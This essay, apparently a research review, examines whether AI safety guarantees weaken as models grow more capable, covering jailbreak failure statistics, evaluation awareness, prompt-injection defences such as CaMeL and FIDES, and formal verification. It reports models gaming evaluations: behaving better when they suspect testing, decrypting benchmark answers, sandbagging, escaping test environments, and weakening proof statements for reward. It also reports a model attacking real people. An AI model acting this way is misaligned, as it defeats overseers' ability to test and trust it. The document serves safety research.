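|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
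| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

Cutting the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.01% reduces the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 attempts from 63% to under 10%. But over 10,000 attempts, the chance is 63% again.

Failures cluster on particular requests, so real attempts are not fully independent. Suppose a model always answers one harmful request in 1,000 and always refuses the rest. Its average failure rate is 0.1%. Repeating one randomly chosen request 1,000 times still has only a 0.1% chance of success, while trying 1,000 randomly chosen requests has a 63% chance. Anyone who finds a request the model answers can then use it every time.

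Larsen's results show this clustering. Of the 3,504 model-request pairs, 87% never produced a full answer in 20 runs. Among the rest, the median number of tries needed to get one was two. Skilled attackers can do better than the calculation suggests because they learn from each refusal instead of trying at random.

A model that refuses every time in testing may still fail later. If it refuses a request 20 times out of 20, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate on that request, under the same settings, is below about 14%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 consecutive refusals. Even that statistical guarantee would apply only to this wording of the request.

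A varied set of requests has the same problem, because the result applies only to requests drawn in the same way. OpenAI built its tests for GPT-5.6 around cases that earlier models handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent average use. OpenAI ran separate alignment tests on a later model, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that observing no failures in such tests doesn't establish reliability across settings.

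A tenfold improvement is still valuable. If a model receives a million harmful requests, cutting its failure rate from 0.1% to 0.01% reduces the expected number of harmful answers from 1,000 to 100. It also gives other safeguards more time to work. If a company suspends accounts after 100 harmful requests, the chance that a user gets a harmful answer before being suspended falls from 9.5% to 1.0%, assuming independent attempts.

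How much a tenfold cut in failures helps depends on the kind of harm. If each fraudulent email does about as much damage as the last, the cut prevents about nine tenths of the damage. But if one answer contains dangerous instructions that anyone can copy, a single failure may be enough to cause the harm, and the cut only means that people need about ten times as many attempts to get that answer.

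## Do tests tell us less as models grow more capable?

Safety tests often find nothing wrong. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company, and found no confirmed case. How much such a result proves depends on how many trials were run and how closely they resembled real use.

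### What a clean record proves

The limit of three failures per million miles for the self-driving car follows from a general rule. After n independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This is because a model that fails with probability p on each trial has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing all n, which is about 5% at p = 3/n and lower for any higher p.

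After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. If people then use the model 10 million times, the test results are still consistent with up to about 10,000 failures.

| Clean trials | Upper limit on the failure rate | Expected failures in 10 million uses, at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 10 |
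| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

The formula doesn't include any property of the model, so a more capable model with the same record gets the same limit. But that limit may no longer be strict enough if the more capable model, like the retailer's newer one, is given more and riskier work. The limit holds only if the trials represent future uses and the testers notice every failure.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

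Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each trial by estimating a request's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a model complies with the request on a single attempt. They estimate it by sampling many replies, or from the probability the model assigns to a particular harmful text.

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n reaches or exceeds. If the highest values follow a common pattern from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, then for large n

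$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

The constants C and k come from the ten riskiest requests in the test. Suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. Written as a power of ten, the probability's exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4. Under the formula, each further tenfold increase in requests shrinks the remaining exponent by a third.

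| Number of requests | Elicitation probability of the riskiest request | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1 million | 6.5% | Forecast |

A tester who made each of the 1,000 requests once would almost certainly see no failures, yet the forecast points to some at larger scale.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for this task, 72% of the forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. Forecasts that are too low are the most serious errors because they give developers false confidence.

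The method assumes that the pattern continues beyond the test. Jones and colleagues checked this for deployments up to a thousand times as large as the test, but 10 million uses is more than 3,000 times as large as a test of 3,000 trials. The method also assumes that test requests and real requests come from the same source. This assumption fails when attackers adapt, as when one expert spent over 7 hours finding a new way past a model's safeguards. It also fails when a model behaves differently in tests than in real use.

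### When "it can't" stops being true

Failure rates don't matter if a model can't do the dangerous thing. *Safety Cases* (2024) lists this inability as one of four arguments that a developer can use in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper orders the four by how powerful the AI is, starting with the least powerful. The last column adds how greater capability affects each argument.

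| Argument | Claim | Effect of greater capability |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system can't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | Ends the argument once the system can |
| Control | The system can't cause one given the precautions around it | Ends the argument once the system can defeat the precautions |
| Trustworthiness | The system could do serious harm but behaves well | None by definition, though evidence of good behaviour may become less reliable |
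| Deference | Credible AI advisers say that the system is safe | May help, if the advisers are honest as well as capable |

The argument from inability is that a model is safe because it cannot cause a particular harm. By definition, this argument fails once the model becomes able to cause that harm, whatever its size, training or number of users. It may still hold for other harms, since a model that has become able to write malicious software may remain unable to do other kinds of damage.

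Developers relied heavily on this argument until about 2025. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes how companies took low benchmark scores as a sign that a model was safe to release, and how quickly those scores rose. LAB-Bench, a test of biology skills, came out in July 2024, and by September OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on correcting errors in laboratory instructions, close to the 79% scored by human experts with internet access. Buck Shlegeris, who researches such tests, predicted that inability arguments would fail within a year. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models during 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

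*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) expects control arguments to eventually fail too. A red team tests the precautions by acting as a misbehaving model and trying to get past them. The test is informative only if the red team is at least as good at this as the model, which becomes hard to show once the model is comparable to human experts. Safety cases would then have to rest on the model's trustworthiness.

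Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, combines several kinds of evidence, including experience with earlier models and monitoring of the training process. It also examines specific capabilities, such as keeping secrets and reasoning in ways that others can't follow. A model that is bad at these would be less able to do harm unnoticed, so narrower forms of the inability argument can still support a claim of safety when the broad one no longer holds.

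Tests of capability can mislead too. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web-search test and decrypted the answers, so its score overstated how well it could search. A model that deliberately did badly would cause a more dangerous error, because developers would accept a false argument that it was unable to cause harm.

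### Models that recognise tests

Once a model can do harm, the case for its safety depends on how it behaves, and its behaviour in tests is harder to interpret if it suspects it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

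Test results can be much weaker evidence when a model suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model passes all 3,000 trials but suspects a test in 96% of them. If suspicion is why it behaves well in those trials, only the other 120 show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. The upper limit on its failure rate when it suspects nothing is then 3/120, or 2.5%, instead of 0.1%. A model that misbehaved 1% of the time when it suspected nothing would have a 30% chance of passing every trial. If suspicion made no difference to its behaviour, that chance would be about one in 12 trillion.

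A model's suspicion that it is being tested weakens the evidence that it is safe, but isn't itself evidence that it is dangerous. A perfectly safe model would also have a clean record, and it could be just as suspicious, since it really is being tested. A model can also consider that it might be in a test without believing that it is.

Some studies suggest that models' awareness of being tested grows with capability, though not smoothly. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell test prompts from ordinary ones. In four model families, the signal grew with model size according to a power law. But *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) examined 11 models at more closely spaced sizes and found no general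 law. Within some families, the signal rose and fell as model size increased, or even declined.

Models may also recognise tests differently as they grow larger. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) reports that smaller models react to a prompt's format, while larger ones often reason about the situation. If so, removing test-like formatting from a prompt would fool a small model but not a large one. The largest model studied had about 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

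Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a forum post that its author calls very tentative, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempted models to cheat, telling them that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

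By contrast, a larger study at OpenAI, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), found that all six models it compared did worse in safety tests than in similar situations in real use, so tests can overstate a danger as well as hide it. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for had a large effect. A wrong description shifted the results in the opposite direction from a correct one.

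The uncertainty already affects how experts read results. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that the testing organisation Apollo Research couldn't fully complete its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model's awareness of being tested made the results too hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise tests.

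Bad behaviour in a test still counts as evidence, even if the model thought nothing was real. During one of the institute's tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

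Testers often look for suspicion in a model's written reasoning, but this reveals less than it used to. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracks this decline and several others.

### More realistic tests and other remedies

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replaced invented test prompts with real ones. They took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had a new model write the next reply. They then asked GPT-5.2 to classify these simulated conversations, along with traditional tests and real conversations, as either tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of runs in every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.12% of the simulated conversations and 5.38% of the real ones.

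The researchers also used the simulation to forecast rates of misbehaviour, which they could check after release. Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The worst forecast, of how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, was 21 times too low.

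Even a realistic simulation is limited by its sample size. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. The conversations also come from people using an older model, and people may give a more capable model work they would never have given the older one.

Agents are harder to test this way because they act on files and websites that the tester has to imitate. Williams and colleagues used another language model to invent the responses that an agent gets from its tools. When that model had access to the original code and records of past responses, among other aids, a GPT-5.4 judge mistook the imitation for the real run 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The UK AI Security Institute has built a simulated workplace for coding agents that substantially reduced how often models considered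 that they might be in a test.

Real use after release provides evidence that no simulation can match. Ten million uses without a failure would put the failure rate below about 3 in 10 million, if the developer could detect every failure and future use stayed similar. This evidence is excellent for frequent, minor harms, but it comes too late for a failure that must not happen even once.

Researchers can also suppress a model's suspicion that it is being tested by changing its internal features. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk, describes how Anthropic damped features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. Ivanov, in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, quotes the Anthropic system card for a later model, in which a similar change moderately increased misbehaviour. The rate stayed below that of the unmodified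 Sonnet 4.5, and random changes had much smaller effects. Such experiments give a rough idea of how a model would behave if it were unaware of being tested, and the second result suggests that the improvement over Sonnet 4.5 did not come from test awareness alone.

Inspection can also uncover some hidden goals. Taylor's personal view is that when researchers deliberately train a model to have a hidden goal that it is aware of, they can usually find the goal, for example by examining the model's internals. Goals that arise by accident may be harder to find.

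Capable models can do much of the testing themselves. When Anthropic searched its records for cases in which a model had reached the open internet during a test, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts. One person spending a minute on each would have needed more than 17 years without a break. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. Reviewing on this scale makes much larger samples practical, so it can tighten the 3/n limit as models improve. However, finding four known incidents doesn't show how many unfamiliar ones the reviewer would miss.

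### Could a perfect test exist?

*The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that greater realism can't solve the problem completely. A test of an untrusted model has to be safe, so testers limit the harm the model can do, but a useful deployment has to give it some power to affect the world. A sufficiently intelligent model could look for this difference. It could behave well whenever it was unsure, and misbehave only when it saw something that couldn't occur in a test, such as a date the testers had forgotten to simulate. Checking a measure of awareness has the same problem, because it requires data from real deployment.

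This argument applies to a model that can spot the difference and would exploit it. Testing alone can't rule out such a model, but tests remain informative about models that can't spot the difference or wouldn't exploit it. The post notes that current systems aren't arbitrarily intelligent and expresses hope of setting an upper bound on the awareness of models with limited capabilities.

The difference between test and deployment also varies with the job. A chatbot answering a homework question has about as much power in a test as in real use, which is one reason the simulated ChatGPT conversations looked so much like real ones. An agent that controls a company's bank account has far more power than one tested with pretend money. The company could raise the agent's spending limit in small steps, so each resembles the last, and better AI could produce more convincing simulations. No theorem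 establishes whether models will get better at recognising tests faster than testers get better at disguising them. But when an agent first gets real power to do irreversible harm, no earlier test can have given it that power.

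## Can a guarantee rest on something other than the model?

A guarantee about the system around a model doesn't depend on how the model behaves in tests. Suppose a company gives an AI agent access to its bank account through a small payment program, which refuses any payment that would take the day's total above $500. The total starts each day at zero and no accepted payment can push it past the limit, so the agent can't spend more than $500 a day. This proof uses no facts about the agent, so it holds for a weak model, a strong model, a model that an attacker has taken over and a model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested.

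A guarantee whose proof doesn't depend on the model is the strongest case against the claim that guarantees necessarily weaken as models grow more capable, because a company can replace its model as often as it likes without changing the proof.

However, the guarantee doesn't cover whether the agent pays the right people, and it assumes that the agent has no other way to move money. A more capable agent might find one, for example by obtaining an employee's password. This assumption needs its own evidence, because in 2026 AI agents escaped several test environments that their developers had expected to contain them.

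### One request through CaMeL

Agents that read emails and websites are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone puts instructions into text the agent will read. Training makes these attacks less likely to work but doesn't rule them out. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a test of 13 leading models that used 272,000 attacks. The attacks succeeded between 0.5% and 8.5% of the time, depending on the model.

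Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL in 2025 to protect agents even when the underlying model is vulnerable. CaMeL separates the user's trusted instructions from the untrusted data that the agent fetches. One language model reads the user's request and writes a short program. Ordinary software runs that program and calls a second language model, which has no access to tools, whenever a step involves untrusted text.

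Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, illustrate this design with a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to her boss, John Doe. The first model writes a program with three steps:

1. Read today's calendar entries and store them as x.
2. Ask the second model to format x.
3. Email x to John Doe's address.

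Suppose a calendar entry contains an attacker's instructions to send the user's files to a stranger. The first model has already written the program and never sees the entry. The second model sees it and may follow the instructions, but it can only return text, which the program puts in the body of the email. The assistant therefore reads the calendar and sends one email to John Doe, whatever the entry says.

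The contents of the email have no such protection. As Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out, the attacker could change the text in any way, so the boss might receive a false schedule. The design also doesn't help if the user pastes an attacker's text into her own request, or if the first model writes the wrong address.

A more capable second model can't weaken the guarantee about the recipient, because the proof already allows for any text that model might return. But the remaining harm could get worse, because a strong model under an attacker's influence might send the boss a convincing request for money instead of the nonsense a weak one might send.

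### Tracking where data came from

A fixed program doesn't suit every request. If a user asks an agent to complete the tasks on her to-do list, the agent can't plan its actions until it has read the list. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a more flexible system from Microsoft. FIDES labels each piece of data with its trust level and who may read it, and a separate program checks these labels before the agent acts.

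When a model combines several pieces of data, the restrictions on each piece also apply to the result. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. The system can then block an email of the summary to Alice without interpreting the text.

Labels can also make an agent useless, because after it reads one untrusted email, everything it writes counts as untrusted, and a strict policy would block most of its later actions. FIDES therefore stores untrusted data in variables, which the main model can pass from one tool to another without reading them. If the main model needs to know something about the contents, a second model without tools answers in a fixed format, such as yes or no. An attacker might still change a yes to a no, but can't insert new instructions.

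Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks and attacks for agents. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack. Without the policy checks, attacks succeeded against every design they tested, including FIDES, so the protection came from the checks rather than the model.

FIDES's usefulness did depend on the model. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent when it used GPT-4o, and 16% more when it used o1, OpenAI's stronger reasoning model. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but here the more capable one completed more tasks under the same guarantee.

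An agent can also ask a person to approve an action that the policy would block. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, so fewer requests are better. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), a basic agent needed 1.5 to 2.6 times as many approvals as agents that tracked labels, which completed just as many tasks.

*Bounded Agents* tests a harsher case, in which the attacker controls the model completely. Claude Haiku 4.5 served as the compromised model, and an enforcement program running outside the model let no data leak in any of four areas of work. But 18 attacks in the experiments succeeded despite the enforcement, since rules against leaking data can't be expected to stop attacks with other aims.

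These designs give up some generality. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, and they limit which tasks their agents can do. If models learn to do more while the permitted tasks stay the same, the guarantee will cover a smaller share of what the models can do. Researchers are trying to widen that share. *Flowsh* (2026) applies labels to a shell, the text interface through which an agent can run almost any program on a computer, and keeps the labels on files from one session to the next.

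### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees that also cover effects on the outside world. In their programme, guaranteed safe AI, a verifier proves that an AI system's actions will meet a specification, provided a world model predicts their effects correctly. Nobody has to understand how the AI system works, because the verifier can check each proposed action.

For a self-driving car, the specification might be a ranked list of driving rules, and the world model would describe the roads, the car and other drivers. While the car is moving, monitors would check that the world model's assumptions still hold, and hand control to a simpler backup system if they don't. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest easier projects, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens.

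"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models from level 0, where there is no world model, to level 5, where none is needed because the specification holds in every possible world. A learned simulator that nobody can inspect is at level 1, and a model that human experts have fully audited is at level 3. The $500 limit comes close to level 5, because the payment program enforces it regardless of what happens elsewhere.

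The obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a guarantee can take account of errors in the world model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers n steps gives a probability of at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

that the system meets its specification in the real world. Like the guarantees for long conversations, this one shrinks with every step, so a more capable system that takes on longer tasks needs a more accurate world model to keep the same guarantee.

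They also reply that an AI system can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would show that accurate predictions are possible. But the system's predictions might exist only inside a network that nobody can read, while a strong guarantee requires a model that people can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate. They propose listing a range of things each person might do and proving safety for all of them. If the range is wide, though, few useful actions may be provably safe. For example, a car that had to allow for any pedestrian stepping into the road at any moment would have to drive very slowly.

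Their remaining reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. That is a good reason to write them down, but they may still be false.

The formula also treats ε as fixed, but a capable planner may seek out the world model's mistakes. Suppose one in every million plans the world model approves is actually dangerous. A system that picks an approved plan at random will almost never pick a dangerous one. But a system that searches ten million approved plans for the most profitable will come across about ten dangerous ones, and it will choose one of them if dangerous shortcuts are the most profitable. In this case greater capability weakens the protection, even though the proof is still correct under its assumptions.

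Dalrymple and colleagues recognise the same problem in specifications. A simple stand-in for "harm" may work well in ordinary situations but fail when a powerful system optimises against it. They suggest conservative specifications, which forbid some harmless actions to be sure of excluding harmful ones, and using AI to find cases where two proposed specifications conflict.

### Finding a proof and checking it

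The verifier doesn't have to be as capable as the AI system, because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding it. For example, it takes a few minutes by hand to check that 193,707,721 times 761,838,257,287 is 2^67 − 1, but finding those two factors by hand could take years.

Dalrymple and colleagues write that a few hundred lines of code are enough to check a formal proof, so people need to understand only that code, not the proof. As in proof-carrying code, a powerful but untrusted AI system can then search for proofs, because the checker rejects any that are wrong. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that proof writing is one of the best uses of language models because, with such a checker, it doesn't matter if they make things up.

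A simple checker avoids the weakness of the fast filters that Ball and colleagues studied, because it only has to confirm that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones, whereas those filters have to determine whether a prompt is harmful. It will still reject some safe programs, as the undecidability theorems imply.

AI systems can now find very long proofs. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude worked largely on its own and wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems.

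### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Software is more relevant to safety than number theory because programs such as the payment limit and the checks in FIDES restrict what a model can do. Until recently, proving such programs correct was extremely laborious. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years.

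Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Libraries are collections of code that other programs use, for example to read images or compress files.

A fuzz test is a small program that feeds many varied inputs to a library to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that 239 of these programs finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on every input smaller than 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all.

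| | seL4 | The 123 libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The code does exactly what its specification says | The test programs finish without crashing |
| Inputs | All | All below 64 megabytes |
| Length of proof | 200,000 lines | About 180 million lines |
| Who wrote the proofs | Human experts, over 20 person-years | Claude |

The projects in the table proved different properties, so the effort they took is not directly comparable. The seL4 proof rules out wrong answers as well as crashes, while a library that never crashes can still give wrong answers. Even proving that a program never crashes had been impractical for most software, because it took experts years of work for a single program.

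OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) is the source for the length of the proofs. It also says that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz tests had missed. One of them, in the libexpat library, let certain inputs overflow the memory set aside for them.

The guarantee has limits besides the size of the input. It covers a library only as the test programs use it, and another program might use it differently. Claude's proofs apply to code compiled for RISC-V chips, and the guarantee assumes that they describe the chip and Linux accurately. Most personal computers and servers use x86 chips, which are harder to describe mathematically. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof that covers a complete x86 program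 running on Linux. The researchers produced it with leading AI models under expert guidance.

These proofs show that more capable models can make it easier to prove guarantees about the software around a model, including the software meant to contain it. None of the proofs covers the behaviour of a language model itself.

### When the proof covers the wrong thing

Making proofs easier to produce doesn't help if they prove the wrong statement. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that its output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. Adding a rule that the output must contain the same numbers as the input fixes this, but a program that follows both rules could still send a copy of the numbers to a stranger.

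*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that such gaps have become the main obstacle now that AI writes so many of the proofs. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but they support it with several experiments. When AI models wrote formal descriptions of existing software, nearly all were grammatically correct, but they matched the software only about 46% of the time. In another study, 89.5% of an AI agent's formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements passed the computer's basic checks, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning.

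Tolmach and Klaus give an example in which researchers gave an AI model the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) is 51. The correct value is 45. The model translated the claim into formal language and added the condition that x is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. Tolmach and Klaus report that this kind of error was worst in the models that were best at translating correct statements. So a model that is more skilled at a task doesn't always produce more trustworthy results.

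A developer who rewards an AI system for finished proofs gives it a reason to weaken the statement it has to prove instead of fixing the program. A more capable system might do this in ways that are harder to notice. The proof checker doesn't prevent this, because it accepts any valid proof, including one of the weaker statement.

Supporters of formal verification can answer that people don't have to let AI write the specification unsupervised. A specification is usually far shorter than its proof, so experts can review it even if nobody could read the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues rate specifications highly when AI assembles them from parts people have checked. Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating software into mathematics by fixed rules, so that correcting one rule corrects every translation that uses it.

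The library project avoided much of this problem because it generated its specifications automatically from existing fuzz tests and proved properties of the compiled code itself, not of an AI model's summary of it. But "doesn't crash" is an unusually easy property to specify. It is much harder to specify "doesn't harm anyone", and nobody has an existing test for it to convert into a specification.

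### Safe parts, unsafe whole

Even correct proofs about every part of a system may not guarantee that the whole system is safe. Spera (2026) proves this in *Safety is Non-Compositional* with an example that needs only three abilities and one rule. Suppose any system that can both read customer records and send messages outside the company can also leak those records, which is forbidden.

| System | Abilities it starts with | Can it leak records? |
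|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Reading records | No |
| Agent B | Sending messages outside | No |
| A and B together | Both | Yes |

Separate checks would approve both agents. The result depends on the rule having two requirements. If every dangerous ability followed from a single other ability, any danger in the combined system would already be present in one of the agents.

Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied dangerous combinations of permissions for decades. The paper's contribution is to describe the problem for AI agents and measure how often abilities depend on each other in this way. In 900 recorded tasks from two public collections, 42.6% included a step that needed several abilities at once. Most such steps are presumably harmless, such as booking a flight, which requires both a price and a visa check.

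The theorem doesn't prevent anyone from checking the combined system. The check starts from all the agents' abilities and keeps applying the rules until nothing new appears, which takes little computation. If the full set is safe, every smaller combination is safe too, so one check is enough. It is also easy to decide whether a given dangerous combination is minimal, meaning that losing any one ability would make it safe, although Spera claims this is computationally hard. The method is to remove each ability in turn and repeat the check, which for ten abilities takes 11 checks including the original. Listing every minimal combination can take far longer, because there may be exponentially many.

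In this framework, adding an ability can never make a system safer, because Spera set up the rules so that they can add abilities but never block them. The result therefore doesn't by itself show that guarantees weaken with capability. Because rules can't block abilities, the framework also can't represent a safeguard such as the payment limit. A more realistic problem is that the list of rules may be incomplete. A combination of abilities that is harmless with a weak model may become dangerous when a stronger one can exploit it, and the check will miss this until someone adds the new rule.

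Checking components separately can guarantee the safety of the whole system if engineers choose properties that combine. For example, if agent A provably never passes customer records to another agent, and agent B has no other access to them, the two are safe together. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach, working out what the whole system must guarantee and then deriving a requirement for each part. Spera concludes that separate checks can never guarantee the safety of the whole, which is true when they test only whether each agent could leak records alone.

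A guarantee can also rest on labels attached to data. If agent A reads a customer record and passes it to agent B, the label goes with it. If B then tries to send the record outside the company, a rule against sending out such records blocks the message. This works even if nobody foresaw that the two agents would work together, as long as the records are labeled correctly and both agents can act only through software that checks the labels.

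## What would count as evidence either way?

An image classifier's certificates can improve as the network grows, while an agent's guarantee for a whole task gets worse as its tasks get longer. It therefore helps to split the expectation that guarantees weaken with capability into three claims, because different evidence would refute each one.

| Claim | What would refute it | What would merely fail to support it |
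|---|---|---|
| Universal: under every method, guarantees weaken as models grow more capable | One sound guarantee that covers the same property for a more capable model and is at least as strong | A stronger guarantee for a different property, or a more capable model that resists more attacks |
| Trend: with current methods, guarantees weaken on average | Results from a representative set of methods, precise enough to rule out an average decline | One method that improves, or a study too small to detect a decline |
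| Conditional: guarantees weaken unless people put more effort into them | Guarantees that hold steady or improve while capability grows and effort stays the same | Guarantees that improve while effort also grows |

The claim that safety guarantees always weaken as models grow more capable is the easiest to refute, because one counterexample is enough. Hu and colleagues' wider LipNeXt networks are a counterexample, since their clean and certified accuracy both rose under the same proof. A proof that a stronger chatbot predicts text better would not refute a claim about harmful answers, because it covers a different property.

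Whether the trend claim holds depends on which methods are averaged. Including certificates for photographs would raise the average, while including guarantees for ever longer conversations would lower it. Testing the conditional claim requires a unit of effort. AI that writes proofs reduces effort measured in hours of human work, but it may increase effort if computing is also counted.

### Ten models and one correlation

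A study can fail to find a trend without ruling one out. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, December 2025) used automated multi-turn attacks to try to make ten leading models comply with 100 harmful requests each. The models had between 12 billion and 1 trillion parameters, and the attacks succeeded on 42% to 100% of requests, depending on the model. The rank correlation between size and attack success was −0.12, where −1 would mean that larger models were always harder to break and +1 that they were always easier. Young concludes that size does not predict robustness.

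Ten models are too few for that conclusion. An approximate 95% interval for the true correlation is

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{arctanh}(-0.12) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{10-3}}\right)$$

which runs from −0.70 to 0.55. The data are therefore consistent with larger models being much harder to break, and also with their being much easier to break.

If the true correlation were −0.4, a test of ten models would have only about a 20% chance of producing a statistically significant result. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 47 models. To show that size hardly matters, by confining the correlation to between −0.2 and 0.2, a study would need about 97 models, even if the observed correlation were exactly zero.

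The result also depends heavily on individual models. The correlation is −0.08 when recalculated from Young's list with tied models sharing a rank. It becomes +0.22 without Kimi K2 Thinking, the hardest model to break. Most of the models use only some of their parameters for each token, and ranking the models by how many they use gives +0.49. None of these figures differs significantly from zero.

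The attacks also succeeded at least 96% of the time on six of the ten models, which is too often to distinguish how well those six resisted them.

### Safeguards and size

Developers of stronger models often spend more on safeguards. Suppose that the attack success rate rises by 10 percentage points with each new model generation if safeguards stay the same, and that doubling the safeguards budget lowers it by 15 points. A developer who doubles the budget every generation will see the rate fall by 5 points each time. An observer who doesn't know about the budget might conclude that capability makes models safer, but the rate would rise by 10 points per generation if the budget stopped growing.

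This is a realistic worry, given how much weight the UK AI Security Institute puts on companies' investment in defences, and companies choose which of their systems get the most advanced safeguards. Outsiders can rarely correct for this because developers seldom disclose how much they spend on safety training.

Growing spending isn't a problem for testing the trend claim, because that claim is about what happens in practice, including the growth in spending. But a test of the conditional claim has to hold spending constant or measure it.

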